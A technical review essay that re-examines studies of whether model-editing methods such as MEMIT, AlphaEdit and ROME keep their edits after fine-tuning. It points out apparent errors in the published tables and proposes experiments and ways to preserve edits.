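Cheng and colleagues tested more than 200 configurations. They edited GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, using 100, 1,000 or 10,000 facts from CounterFact or zsRE. They then fine-tuned the models with LoRA, DoRA or full fine-tuning, mostly on 170,000 commonsense reasoning questions. The table shows success rates in Llama 2 before and after LoRA.

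| Test set | Number of edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 100 | 86.0% → 76.3% | 93.3% → 58.0% |
| zsRE | 1,000 | 51.4% → 46.5% | 93.2% → 50.5% |
| zsRE | 10,000 | 48.6% → 48.6% | 84.3% → 46.0% |
| CounterFact | 100 | 100% → 94.0% | 100% → 66.0% |
| CounterFact | 1,000 | Unreliable | 99.1% → 52.4% |
| CounterFact | 10,000 | 87.0% → 70.2% | 87.4% → 37.9% |

After LoRA fine-tuning, AlphaEdit's success on 1,000 zsRE edits fell from 93.23% to 50.45%. This is the largest fall for LoRA on zsRE, although Cheng and colleagues call it the largest without that qualification. In GPT-2 XL, for example, the success of 100 AlphaEdit edits on CounterFact fell from 100% to 19% after full fine-tuning.

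The comparison with MEMIT at 1,000 zsRE edits is misleading because MEMIT started at only 51.4%. It lost 4.9 points and AlphaEdit lost 42.8, but AlphaEdit still ended with the higher score. The low start is probably a real weakness of MEMIT. *MEMOIR* (2025) reports that MEMIT's success on zsRE in Llama 2 7B fell from 84% to 4% as the number of edits increased, while AlphaEdit's fell from 100% to 86%. The edits that MEMIT does install may also be the easiest to keep.

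The comparison at 100 zsRE edits is fairer. AlphaEdit started with the higher score but lost 35.37 points and ended below MEMIT, which lost 9.73. CounterFact gives even better evidence because the two methods started level at 100 edits and almost level at 10,000. AlphaEdit lost 34 points at 100 edits and 50 at 10,000, while MEMIT lost 6 and 17. DoRA produced similar gaps on CounterFact.

The table omits MEMIT's result for 1,000 CounterFact edits because the published row is identical to the zsRE row, including the scores after all three kinds of fine-tuning. The score of 51.38% before fine-tuning is also implausible, since MEMIT reached 100% with 100 CounterFact edits and 87% with 10,000.

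AlphaEdit's disadvantage is much less clear in the other models. Excluding the repeated row, the two methods have 51 pairs of results that match in number of edits, test set, model and fine-tuning method. The next table counts the pairs in which each method lost more percentage points.

| Model | AlphaEdit lost more | MEMIT lost more | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 7 | 0 |
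| GPT-J | 8 | 7 | 3 |

In GPT-2 XL, six of the eleven cases come from full fine-tuning, and those scores look suspicious. AlphaEdit's success rate was 21.92% after both 1,000 and 10,000 CounterFact edits, and its scores for paraphrased prompts and related facts were also identical. That rate is close to the 22.1% that Suresh and Hariharan measured in unedited GPT-2 XL when they repeated AlphaEdit's original experiments. Full fine-tuning may have removed every AlphaEdit edit, but the success rate for MEMIT's 1,000 edits hardly changed under the same training (93.4% to 92.6%). The test may also have used an unedited model by mistake. Excluding the full fine-tuning results, MEMIT lost more than AlphaEdit in seven of the twelve GPT-2 XL comparisons.

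The evidence is therefore strong that AlphaEdit's edits fade faster in Llama 2, but it does not support a general rule. The Llama 2 result still contradicts the simple decay model, which predicts that edits in little-used directions last longer.

### Does full fine-tuning erase more than LoRA?

Cheng and colleagues report that, averaged over three models, full fine-tuning lowered zsRE success by 38.1% of its starting value, compared with 29.9% for DoRA and 28.7% for LoRA. They conclude that full fine-tuning erases the most edits and that DoRA erases slightly more than LoRA, but their own success rates support neither conclusion well.

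The labels for LoRA and DoRA have changed places between the table of success rates and the table of average falls. For 100 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, success fell from 99.07% to 88.79% with LoRA, a relative fall of 10.38%, but the second table gives this figure under DoRA. The table of flip ratios agrees with the labels in the table of success rates. The second table also contains a few values that don't match any of the success rates. Recalculating the average falls from the success rates gives:

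| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | DoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 4.5% | 21.7% | 24.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | 35.4% | 44.8% | 42.3% |
| Llama 2 | 74.4% | 25.0% | 19.7% |

LoRA now has a slightly larger average fall than DoRA (30.5% against 28.7%), but this order may be due to a copying error. For 100 AlphaEdit edits, the DoRA scores of both GPT-J and Llama 2 match the scores before fine-tuning to two decimals. Without those two settings, DoRA again has the larger average fall, so the data do not show which method erases more.

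Full fine-tuning erased more edits than LoRA on average, but only because of Llama 2. It erased fewer in the other two models. After MEMIT made 100 zsRE edits, full fine-tuning lowered their success rate from 86.0% to 22.7% in Llama 2, but only from 99.1% to 98.0% in GPT-J.

Llama 2 seems to have suffered general damage during full fine-tuning. Without any edits, it averaged 54.6% on the eight reasoning tasks it was trained on, compared with 79.9% after LoRA. With 100 MEMIT edits, it averaged 78.0% after LoRA but only 35.7% after full fine-tuning, close to the roughly 35% expected from random guessing. The edited model lost most of its edits during full fine-tuning and also failed to learn the tasks, probably because the training settings did not suit it. A full fine-tuning run that matched LoRA's task performance might have preserved many more edits.

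GPT-2 XL did not learn the tasks either. Without edits, it averaged 35.3% after LoRA and 28.6% after full fine-tuning. Training can therefore remove edits even when the model learns nothing useful, but we can't infer from these results how many edits a successful fine-tuning run would remove.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-J kept more edits than Llama 2 because its MLP matrices are larger. They give 16,384 inputs for GPT-J and 14,336 for Llama 2, but 14,336 is the figure for Llama 3 8B, and Llama 2 7B has 11,008. The number of inputs cannot explain why Llama 2 kept most of its MEMIT edits under LoRA but lost most of them under full fine-tuning. Total model size does not explain the results either, since Llama 2 has more parameters than GPT-J but lost more edits on average.

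#### Two more tables to avoid

Cheng and colleagues also report that training only some layers of Llama 2 removed more edits than training all of them, but this comparison uses scores from a different model. With 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, the printed success rate after training all layers is 90.55%. This figure is from GPT-2 XL, as are the other five scores printed for the edited model and the model with all layers trained. The main results give 56.9% for Llama 2 with the same fine-tuning method. The rate was 57.8% after training only the edited layers and 60.3% after training only the others, so neither removed more edits than training all layers.

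The published table for Llama 3.1 is unusable because almost all the scores in each fine-tuning column end in the same two decimals, such as .12 for LoRA after MEMIT, and one success rate is negative. Cheng and colleagues say that Llama 3.1 behaved much like Llama 2, but these figures can't support that claim.

### Edited facts and pretrained facts

Comparing edits with facts from pretraining shows whether fine-tuning damages edits in particular or the model's knowledge in general. Wen and Zhang chose 50 CounterFact facts to edit and 100 others as a control, with no subjects, relations or answers in common. For every fact, the model's probability for the true answer had to exceed that of the next most likely token by at least 0.1. In GPT-2 XL, the average probability was about 0.41 for the true answers and 0.09 for the next most likely tokens.

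Wen and Zhang compared four ways of installing the new facts. ROME edited layer 6, and MEMIT edited layers 3 to 8. Plain fine-tuning trained one matrix in layer 1 on the new fact. MALMEN, which uses a separately trained network to turn gradients into an edit, changed the last six layers. MEMIT edited ten facts at once, while the other methods made one edit per model. Wen and Zhang continued editing until every edit worked, which avoids the problem of MEMIT's low starting scores in Llama 2.

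A fact counted as retained if the first word of the model's answer, ignoring common words such as "the", was correct. This is stricter than CounterFact's usual rule. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B after training on up to 100,000 instructions and answers.

| Editing method | Edited facts retained | Pretrained facts retained |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 63.4% | 83.1% |
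| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

With 50 edits, each rate for edited facts has a standard error of roughly 5 to 7 points. The gap between ROME and MALMEN is far larger than that error, but the gap between MALMEN and plain fine-tuning is less certain.

Fine-tuning removed almost a fifth of MALMEN's edits but caused almost no net loss of pretrained facts. This difference is larger than the table suggests, because the two percentages have different starting points. All the edited facts were correct when fine-tuning began, while accuracy on the pretrained facts had already fallen from 100% to about 80% during editing and then stayed near 80%.

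It is odd that a single edit would remove a fifth of the unrelated facts. GPT-2 XL lost a similar share when it was fine-tuned without any edit. Perhaps a fifth of the facts were so fragile that almost any change would remove them, or the retention test differed from the rule used to select the facts. Testing the unedited model with the same procedure would help show which explanation is right.

Pretrained facts in GPT-2 XL survived better than ROME edits, even though the edited answers started above 99% probability and the pretrained answers averaged about 60%. A control group matched on initial probability would be useful, but here it would probably make the edits look even more fragile.

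MALMEN edited late layers and ROME edited early ones, so the results do not show whether the method or the layer position caused the difference. Late edits have more trained layers below them, which could increase key drift, but fewer above them that could change how the model uses the edit. Applying both methods to the same layers would separate the two explanations.

### The effect of the training data

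The ranking of the editing methods changed with the training data. Wen and Zhang found that in GPT-2 XL, edits made with ROME and MEMIT survived least often after training on web text, film reviews or instructions. But after training on factual statements, ROME edits survived most often, while edits made with MALMEN and plain fine-tuning survived less often than they did after the other kinds of training.

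Wen and Zhang suggest that ROME ties an edit to the short factual format of CounterFact, and that training on the same format preserves it. Under the decay model, this training would probably weaken a ROME edit if similar statements also produce similar keys. The amount of training may partly explain the results. One pass through the 3,000 factual statements took about 12 steps at less than half the learning rate used for the web text, which took about 235 steps. A smaller weight change could explain why ROME kept more edits, but not why MALMEN kept fewer. The layers MALMEN edits may matter, because learning to complete factual statements could particularly affect the last layers, but nobody has tested this.

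Cheng and colleagues also replaced the commonsense training questions with HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Edit success was lower after training on HotpotQA in five of the six settings they list. The largest gap was in GPT-J with 100 zsRE edits made by MEMIT, where success was 75.6% after HotpotQA and 89.9% after the commonsense questions. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training on factual knowledge removes more edits, but the two datasets also differ in size and in the form of their answers. A better test would use factual questions in a single format and vary how much they overlap with the edited facts.

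### Edits to image models

He et al. compared two editors for image models. ReFACT changes the text encoder, which turns a written prompt into vectors. They used it to change how objects look or who holds a certain role. UCE uses a closed-form formula to change attention matrices in the part of the model that generates the image. They used it to reduce gender bias and remove unsafe content. They then fine-tuned the edited models, either on 1,220 cartoon images using full fine-tuning, LoRA or DoRA, or with DreamBooth, which teaches a model to draw a particular object or animal from a few examples.

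He and colleagues conclude that UCE's edits last longer and recommend it to users who want to keep their edits. But they never used UCE and ReFACT for the same kind of edit, so the difference could come from the tasks. They also report that fine-tuning affected the appearance and role edits made with ReFACT less than the gender edits made with UCE, which suggests the opposite. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, 82% to 84% of the ReFACT edits worked after LoRA and 75% to 82% after DoRA.

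The choice of trained layers also makes the comparison unfair. According to the methods section, LoRA and DoRA trained only the text encoder. This would change the component that ReFACT edits but not the matrices that UCE edits, so UCE's edits could suffer only from changes in their inputs. According to the appendix, however, LoRA and DoRA left the text encoder frozen, which would give ReFACT the advantage. A fair test would make the same edit with both methods and fine-tune both edited components.

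The average gender bias score over six jobs fell from 0.77 in the base model to 0.55 after editing, but the results are less clear than this drop suggests.

| Fine-tuning | Bias without the edit | Bias with the edit | Share of the edit's effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.77 | 0.61 | 73% |
| DoRA | 0.71 | 0.55 | 73% |
| LoRA | 0.77 | 0.49 | 124% |
| DreamBooth | 0.78 | 0.59 | 82% |

He et al. report the size of each change without its sign, so improvements count as losses. They call the result for teachers after LoRA the largest loss, but the bias score fell from 0.53 to 0.24, which is closer to an equal balance by their definition. Chance may also explain much of the variation. With 30 images per job, a score near 0.55 has a standard error of about 0.15, which is larger than the average change of 0.06 for DreamBooth and 0.12 for each of the other methods.

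For unsafe content, the conclusion depends on how one counts images that the model's safety filter blocked. Each row in the next table covers the same 50 prompts.

| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Unsafe images | Blocked images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Edited | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Full fine-tuning only | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Edited, then full fine-tuning | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| LoRA only | 14 | 4 | 18 |
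| Edited, then LoRA | 11 | 4 | 15 |
| DoRA only | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Edited, then DoRA | 5 | 0 | 5 |

If only visibly unsafe images count, full fine-tuning removed the edit's entire effect and DoRA removed most of it, but the edit survived both if blocked images also count as unsafe. LoRA removed most of the effect by either measure. The zeros could also mean that the filter was off during those tests, as it was for some of the example images in the appendix. Running every model with the filter off would remove the ambiguity.

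The figures for FLUX, a newer image model, are inconsistent. Safe images fell from 43 to 40 after fine-tuning, and He and colleagues report that 12 of the original 43 changed category. That leaves 31 safe images, and only seven others could have become safe, so the total after fine-tuning could be at most 38, not 40.

### Results on newer models

Llama 3 8B, from 2024, appears to be the newest language model with usable published results from these fine-tuning experiments. Those results cover only three editing methods and one kind of fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues also tried a DeepSeek model but did not fine-tune it because too few of its zsRE edits worked. Their best choice of layers gave about 32% success with 1,000 edits, and no choice gave more than 4% with 10,000.

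The closest recent work, *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), tests how well earlier edits survive later ones. It covers up to 6,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B, with GPT-2 XL and GPT-J for comparison. One baseline trains a new rank-8 LoRA adapter for each fact and merges it into the edited layers before training the next. Fine-tuning baselines of this kind deteriorated quickly. Because each adapter learns only one fact, the result does not show how many edits would survive ordinary fine-tuning on a larger dataset.

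## Why projection edits can fade faster than the simple theory predicts

In the one-layer decay model, an edit lasts indefinitely if it responds only to directions that the fine-tuning text never uses. AlphaEdit is designed to use such directions, yet in Llama 2 its edits faded much faster than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that edits in the null space are vulnerable because the model's outputs barely depend on how the weights act there. The fine-tuning loss therefore doesn't penalise changes in these directions, so training can overwrite the edit with conflicting information.

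Plain gradient steps stay within the span of the training keys, so they don't change the weights along unused directions. *Normalized Direction-preserving Adam* (2017) gives the same rule for gradient descent with momentum. The premise of this explanation is reasonable, but its conclusion follows only if something other than plain gradients changes the weights along an unused direction.

Later updates in the null space would also have to hurt AlphaEdit's edits more than MEMIT's. Random changes there would harm any fact whose key has a component in the null space, whichever method edited it. They could cancel AlphaEdit's expected advantage, but they could not make its edits fade faster than MEMIT's. For that to happen, training must counteract AlphaEdit's edits more strongly, or those edits must fail after less damage.

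### A loose projection

AlphaEdit's eigenvalue cutoff keeps some directions that ordinary text uses slightly. AlphaEdit also estimates the null space from a finite sample of keys, as *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes, so the fine-tuning text may use directions that the sample did not. Cheng and colleagues mostly trained on multiple-choice questions, which differ in form from the facts AlphaEdit samples.

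In the decay model, an edit that avoids only the most heavily used directions can fade much faster than a single-fact MEMIT edit, which reduces the weight of every direction in proportion to its use. According to Yang and colleagues, AlphaEdit's edits avoid only the most heavily used directions in Llama 3 8B, which could explain why AlphaEdit does worse than MEMIT. The theory may therefore be correct about strict projections but not apply to AlphaEdit's default settings. Nobody has reported how many directions the projection removes in Llama 2.

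AlphaEdit keeps only directions with eigenvalues below 0.01. If the fine-tuning text uses these directions no more than the sample did, the squared-error model predicts that an edit loses 10% of its strength only when τ reaches about 10. At a learning rate of 0.0001, that takes more than 100,000 plain gradient steps. When edits fade faster than this, either the fine-tuning keys are much larger in these directions, the loss is far more sensitive to the layer's output than the model assumes, or the optimiser speeds up the decay.

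### Writing by Adam and LoRA

Adam can make these edits fade faster, because it lets a weak but consistent gradient move a weight about as fast as a strong one. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) derives this for gradients well above Adam's small stabilising constant. In fine-tuning, however, the new task's gradients usually set most of the scale Adam uses to normalise updates, so an edit that disturbs the training text more should still be corrected more strongly. A loose projection combined with Adam is thus the most plausible explanation of the gap between AlphaEdit and MEMIT, but it remains untested.

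Adam's leak into unused directions is easier to isolate because it comes from scaling every weight separately. If Adam used one scaling factor for each row of the matrix, every row of the update would stay in the span of the training keys. If edits survive with this version but not with ordinary Adam, the leak causes the loss.

LoRA complicates the test because its random input matrix takes the update outside the span even with plain gradients, and because Adam's effect also depends on how the adapter is factored. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) considers a product UVᵀ, which has the same form as LoRA's BA. Applying the same rotation to both factors leaves the product and the loss unchanged. The rotated and original versions keep the same product under gradient descent, but they can diverge under ordinary Adam. Two adapters that start out equivalent could therefore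 overwrite an edit differently under Adam.

### Key drift

A long read vector makes an edit sensitive to key drift, but AlphaEdit's ridge term limits the vector's length. AlphaEdit could still lose more of an edit than MEMIT if keys drift mainly along moderately busy directions.

Fine-tuning can move representations far enough to matter. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning moved the representations of held-out entities by a cosine distance of about 11%. If the vectors before and after training have equal length, they differ by about 47% of that length. With self-distillation, which trains a model towards its own earlier predictions, the cosine distance was about 5%, which corresponds to a difference of about 32% of the length. The entities also moved relative to each other. These figures are for hidden states, so they give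 only a rough idea of how far keys drift.

In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested how edits respond when the keys change but the weights don't. They trained a prefix of 16 input vectors to make an edited model return to its old answers, then put the same prefix before prompts about 1,000 other edited facts. The table shows how often the unedited model's top prediction returned.

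| Model | MEMIT edits | AlphaEdit edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 79% | 80% |
| GPT-J | 80% | 82% |
| Llama 3 8B | 84% | 85% |

Baser and colleagues optimised each prefix to reverse edits, and AlphaEdit's edits were hardly more vulnerable to these prefixes than MEMIT's. This is evidence against key drift as the cause of the gap, but it is indirect because fine-tuning may move keys in different directions than these prefixes do.

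They also measured the length of Δk at the subject's last token in the MEMIT models. Its sum over the edited layers fell by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama 3. A change in the key can therefore suppress most of an intact edit. But the fall was about as large for facts whose old answer did not return, so the edit's strength at the layer alone does not determine which answer the model gives.

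### Changes in later layers

Wen and Zhang made ROME edits in layer 1 of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and then fine-tuned only the layers beyond layer 10, 20, 30 or 40. If the embeddings were also frozen, neither the edited matrix nor the fact's key could change. More edits survived when training started at a later layer, and edits lasted as well as pretrained facts when only the layers beyond 40 were trained. Changes to layers after the edited one must have caused the extra loss of edits when training started at an earlier layer.

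In a second experiment, they edited layer 10 and trained only five consecutive layers at a time. Edits survived least when the five were centred on layer 10. That group includes the edited matrix and the two layers below it, so overwriting and key drift could both have contributed.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments with AlphaEdit in Llama 2 also suggest that the damage has several sources. Training only the edited layers lowered the success rate of 100 edits from 96% to 66%, and training only the other layers lowered it to 72%. If the two losses added up, training all layers would leave 42%, but the success rate in the main results was 61%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that each layer changes more when fewer layers are trained. Another explanation may be that the same fragile edits fail in both cases.

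Changes in later layers do not readily explain why AlphaEdit does worse than MEMIT. The two methods search for the desired value in much the same way, so later layers should receive similar outputs from both unless one method delivers less of the residual.

### Thin margins and unequal starts

For some facts, AlphaEdit may leave the new answer with only a small lead over the old one. Verma and colleagues point out that projection weakens an edit most when the fact's key lies largely in busy directions. In the three-dimensional example, projecting ROME's read vector onto the third axis without recomputing it would leave 79% of the intended response.

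On average, though, the two methods give new facts in Llama 3 8B almost the same probability. A high initial probability also doesn't guarantee survival. Wen and Zhang's ROME edits started with a higher probability than pretrained facts but still faded faster. A group of AlphaEdit edits could still be weak despite the similar averages, so a proper test would compare edits with equal margins.

Unequal starting success cannot explain the clearest gap in Llama 2, where both methods started with similar success rates, but it could easily distort a comparison on newer models. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 CounterFact edits in sequence, MEMIT's success rate was 48.0% in Llama 3 8B and 71.4% in Olmo 3 7B, while AlphaEdit's exceeded 99% in both. AlphaEdit's initial success rate also varies by model. Suresh and Hariharan found that it ranged from 99.8% in Qwen2.5 3B to 45.3% in Gemma 2 2B. A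 fair comparison would include only facts that both methods had installed successfully.

### What the activations show

Cheng and colleagues measured activations on 40 prompts about edited facts and 40 from the fine-tuning tasks. Fine-tuning moved the activations further than editing did, and in a nearly perpendicular direction, so they suggest that fine-tuning overwhelms the small, local change made by an edit.

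The comparison of sizes is biased towards this conclusion, because the averages include both kinds of prompt and an edit should change little on the fine-tuning tasks. A further analysis of GPT-J supports this concern. Cheng and colleagues used UMAP, a method for plotting high-dimensional data, to see whether activations from the different models formed separate groups. Activations from the fine-tuned models were separate from the others on task prompts, but activations from all the models overlapped on prompts about edited facts.

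The near-perpendicular direction also has a simple explanation. Cheng and colleagues compared the shift caused by editing with the shift in a fine-tuned model that had never been edited. That model had no edit for training to reverse, so this result does not show whether fine-tuning reverses edits. A better test would measure the difference between the edited and unedited models' activations before and after fine-tuning both. If the difference shrinks, training has weakened the edit's effect. If it stays the same but the answer changes, the edit is still active and something else outweighs it. Cheng and colleagues had already trained the four models this test requires.

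The 20 surviving edits in the sample had moved the activations further than the 20 erased ones. We would expect this if all edits suffer similar damage and the weakest fail first, whatever causes the damage. The comparison did not separate AlphaEdit edits from MEMIT edits, so it doesn't help explain the gap between the two methods.

The results on direction for these two groups are contradictory. Cheng and colleagues write that erased edits resembled the fine-tuning shift slightly more, citing the higher curves in the top row of their figure. But the figure's caption labels the top row as the surviving edits. If the caption is correct, the surviving edits resembled the shift more, so neither version is safe to use.

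### Erased or only masked

An edit that no longer determines the answer may still be present in the weights. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, studied this possibility for facts learned in pretraining. Their explanation starts from the observation that the keys of different facts share a component. If the answers in the new training data come from a small part of the vocabulary, many training errors point the same way, and gradient steps shift the outputs for all the old facts in much the same way towards the new answers. The old answers no longer rank first, but the differences between the old facts' outputs remain. Changes specific to each fact build up more slowly and cause lasting damage.

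Palit and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning OLMo 2 1B on new facts about invented people or real products. For each weight matrix in the transformer blocks, they calculated the update and subtracted its strongest singular component, which typically accounted for about 15% of the update's squared norm. Before fine-tuning, the model recalled 87% of the old facts.

| New facts | Training steps | Old facts recalled | Old facts recalled after the subtraction |
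|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% |

Subtracting a random rank-one matrix of the same norm made no difference. Removing the strongest component also lowered recall of the new facts about the invented people, from 90% to 40% at 400 steps. In the product run, the altered model recalled 66% of the new facts and 79% of the old ones. When ordinary training had reached 66% on the new facts, the model recalled only 72% of the old ones, so removing the component did more than return the model to an earlier stage of training.

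A shared shift should affect edited facts too, although Palit and colleagues did not test weight edits. The commonsense questions in Cheng and colleagues' experiments have multiple-choice or yes-or-no answers, so the training answers probably come from a small set of words. A strong shared shift should appear under that condition. The shift would affect AlphaEdit and MEMIT alike, so it could explain why edits disappear but not why AlphaEdit's disappear faster.

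The answers that replace erased edits fit this account fairly well. Wen and Zhang found that a model that had lost a ROME edit usually answered with another term of the same kind, such as a different country or instrument, and rarely with the original answer. Cheng and colleagues noticed that the replacements were often common words. The edits that survived also tended to have common targets, such as "English" and "piano", while one erased edit had the target "Lecanorales", an order of fungi. A shift towards common words would produce this pattern, although these are a few hand-picked examples.

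Wen and Zhang infer that ROME had erased the old fact because the original answer rarely appeared. Baser and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about that inference, because their prefixes brought back most of the old answers after edits with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and three other methods. However, the prefixes do more than undo edits, since they also raised average factual recall in unedited models from 35.8% to 55.1%.

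Palit and colleagues' subtraction would directly test whether fine-tuning erased the edits. It must use the update F, because the strongest component of the whole trained matrix may be the edit itself. If the new answers return after the subtraction, fine-tuning had only masked the edits.

#### Edits that start working after fine-tuning

Cheng and colleagues call edits that succeed only after fine-tuning "emergent edits". In GPT-2 XL, full fine-tuning raised the success of 1,000 MEMIT edits on zsRE from 77.9% to 81.2%. One CounterFact edit was meant to change the native language of Symeon of Polotsk from Russian to French. The edited model still output "Russian", but it output "French" after fine-tuning.

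If conflicts between edits in a batch cause such cases, as Cheng and colleagues suggest, one edit may raise the probability of "English" while another lowers it to install "Russian". Once fine-tuning weakens the second edit, the first can take effect, which would mean it had been in the weights all along.

Installing the failed edit alone would test whether other edits were blocking it. If it works alone, they probably were. If it still fails, fine-tuning may have made a common answer more likely.

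### An experiment to separate the explanations

No published experiment separates these explanations, but one could do so in Llama 2 7B, where the gap between AlphaEdit and MEMIT is clearest:

1. Make all the edits in one middle layer, so that every other layer is clearly before or after them. Use MEMIT, AlphaEdit with its default cutoff, and AlphaEdit with a much lower cutoff. Give each fact the same residual in all three versions, and adjust the edits until the layer delivers it in full. About 400 facts per version would give a difference in survival a standard error of roughly 3 percentage points.
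2. Fine-tune separate copies in four ways: only the layers before the edit, only the edited matrix, only the layers after it, and the whole model. Train an unedited copy in each way too. Stop all runs at the same task loss and record how far the weights have moved.
3. Repeat the runs that train the edited matrix with plain gradient descent, ordinary Adam, Adam with one scaling factor per row, and LoRA.
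4. At regular intervals, record q·k', Fk' and the margin for every edit. In a batch, replace q·k' with the share of the residual that the layer still delivers. Split Fk' into the part along r, which can cancel the edit, and the rest, which can promote a competing answer.
5. Copy the update from each unedited run into the matching edited models and test the edits again. If AlphaEdit still does worse, its edits are more sensitive to the same damage. If the gap disappears, training had pushed back harder against AlphaEdit's edits.

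| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| AlphaEdit's edits fade faster with ordinary Adam but not with one scaling factor per row | Adam writes outside the span of the training keys |
| The gap remains with one scaling factor per row but closes with the lower cutoff | The fine-tuning text uses directions that the default projection keeps |
| The gap appears when only earlier layers change, and q·k' falls further for AlphaEdit | Key drift |
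| The gap appears when only later layers change | Later layers use the two methods' outputs differently |
| The gap disappears among edits with equal initial margins | Thin margins |
| The gap disappears once every edit starts at full strength | Unequal starting strength |
| Lost edits return after subtracting the strongest component of F | Masking |

More than one result may appear, since the causes can act together. The runs that train only the edited matrix are the best place to start because they keep the fact's key and the later layers fixed, so any loss of the edit must come from F. They also need far less memory than runs that train the whole model.

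## Choosing how to keep an edit or remove it

Nobody has settled which cause damages edits most, and each remedy blocks only some of the possible causes. For example, freezing the edited matrix prevents overwriting but not key drift. This section lists the options for keeping an edit roughly in order of the resources they require.

### Editing after fine-tuning

If a developer fine-tunes first and edits last, no later update can change the edited matrix, the fact's key or the layers that use the edit. Cheng et al. and Wen and Zhang always edited first, so neither tested this order. The editing formulas apply to a fine-tuned model as to any other. The main uncertainty is whether the edits harm performance on the newly learned task.

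The developer should compute k*, v* and C in the fine-tuned model. Reusing the old C saves a pass over a large text sample, and a ROME edit would still map k* to v* because q·k* = 1 for any invertible C. But the edit might change the model's behavior on ordinary text more than necessary.

Editing a model before fine-tuning can also make it worse at the new task. Cheng and colleagues found that earlier edits lowered scores on that task by an average of 6% with LoRA, 7% with DoRA and 15% with full fine-tuning. Most of the 15% drop comes from Llama 2, whose full fine-tuning runs went badly anyway. MEMIT generally did less harm than AlphaEdit. Editing after fine-tuning avoids this interference with training, but the edits could still damage the new skill directly, so the developer should test the model on the task again afterwards.

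A company that publishes an edited model for others to fine-tune cannot wait until after fine-tuning to make the edit. A developer who derives many models from one original would have to edit each one separately afterward.

### Re-editing what was lost

The next option is to test every edit after fine-tuning and reinstall the ones that failed. The number of repairs varies greatly. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 2 with AlphaEdit would have needed about 476 repairs after LoRA, while 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J would have needed only about 220 after full fine-tuning. These counts use CounterFact's lenient rule. A test that requires the new answer to rank first would probably find more failures.

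The repair should start from what the layer produces now:

r = v* − (W + Δ + F)k'

If the layer still produces 60% of the old edit's intended change and nothing else is different, the new edit needs to add only the missing 40%. Adding the full original residual again would bring the total to 160%.

Repairs can interfere with edits that survived, so the developer needs to retest every edit, along with some unrelated facts and the new task. No study discussed here measured how many rounds of repair a fine-tuned model needs. The developer also needs a list of the edited facts and suitable prompts for retesting them.

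### Freezing layers

Freezing the edited layer and everything below it, including the embeddings, prevents both overwriting and key drift. Only changes in later layers can then harm the edit.

In Wen and Zhang's experiments on GPT-2 XL, training the five layers around the edit harmed it most. When training changed only the layers beyond layer 40 of 48, edits lasted as well as pretrained facts. Freezing the other layers did not reduce retention of the pretrained facts.

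Every run continued to the same performance threshold on the new task, so the improvement did not come from learning less of it. Runs with more frozen layers needed more passes through the data to reach that threshold. Wen and Zhang therefore list slower training as a drawback of freezing, along with a reduced ability to learn new material.

#### A result that seems to contradict this

Cheng and colleagues report that training only the unedited layers of Llama 2 removed more AlphaEdit edits than training all layers. If that were true, freezing the edited layers would be worse than useless. But the printed all-layer success rates match GPT-2 XL's, so the table also gives Llama 2's own rates:

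| Layers trained | Success of 100 edits | Success of 1,000 edits | Task score with 100 edits | Task score with 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, as printed | 98.0% | 90.6% | 81.7% | 81.0% |
| All, from the main results | 61.0% | 56.9% | Not compared | Not compared |
| Edited layers only | 66.0% | 57.8% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Unedited layers only | 72.0% | 60.3% | 80.6% | 72.5% |

The task scores in the printed row must come from a different model, since GPT-2 XL averaged only about 35% on these tasks after LoRA. The row therefore seems to combine results from two models.

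With Llama 2's own success rates, the result is no longer surprising. Training all layers removed the most edits, and training only the unedited layers removed the fewest. But the differences are small, and each rate has a standard error of about 5 points with 100 edits and 1.6 points with 1,000, so training only the edited layers may remove as many edits as training all layers.

This correction is an inference from matching numbers, and it does not explain why the same table gives a success rate of 96% for 100 edits before fine-tuning, while the main results give 100% for both Llama 2 and GPT-2 XL.

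#### Which layers to freeze

Even after the correction, freezing only the edited layers gave weak protection. The layers below them kept training, which can change the facts' keys. Wen and Zhang had more success when they froze those lower layers too, so a developer should freeze every layer from the bottom of the model to the last edited one.

For MEMIT edits in layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, this leaves 19 of the 28 layers free to train. It can't be done for edits in the last layers, where Wen and Zhang placed their MALMEN edits, because no layers would be left to train. They also warn that the approach fails when successive edits occupy every layer.

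### Training the edit on paraphrases

Wen and Zhang suggest that pretrained facts last longer partly because the model learned them from many different phrasings, whereas an edit often relies on one. The second version of their paper supports this idea with the finding that edits trained on enough paraphrases lasted at least as well as pretrained facts. Unlike freezing, training on paraphrases requires no control over later training, so it suits a company that publishes an edited model.

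Linear algebra suggests one reason why it works. Suppose two wordings of a fact produce the keys k₁ and k₂, and the edit has to work fully for both. Then q·k₁ = 1 and q·k₂ = 1, which means that

q·(k₁ − k₂) = 0

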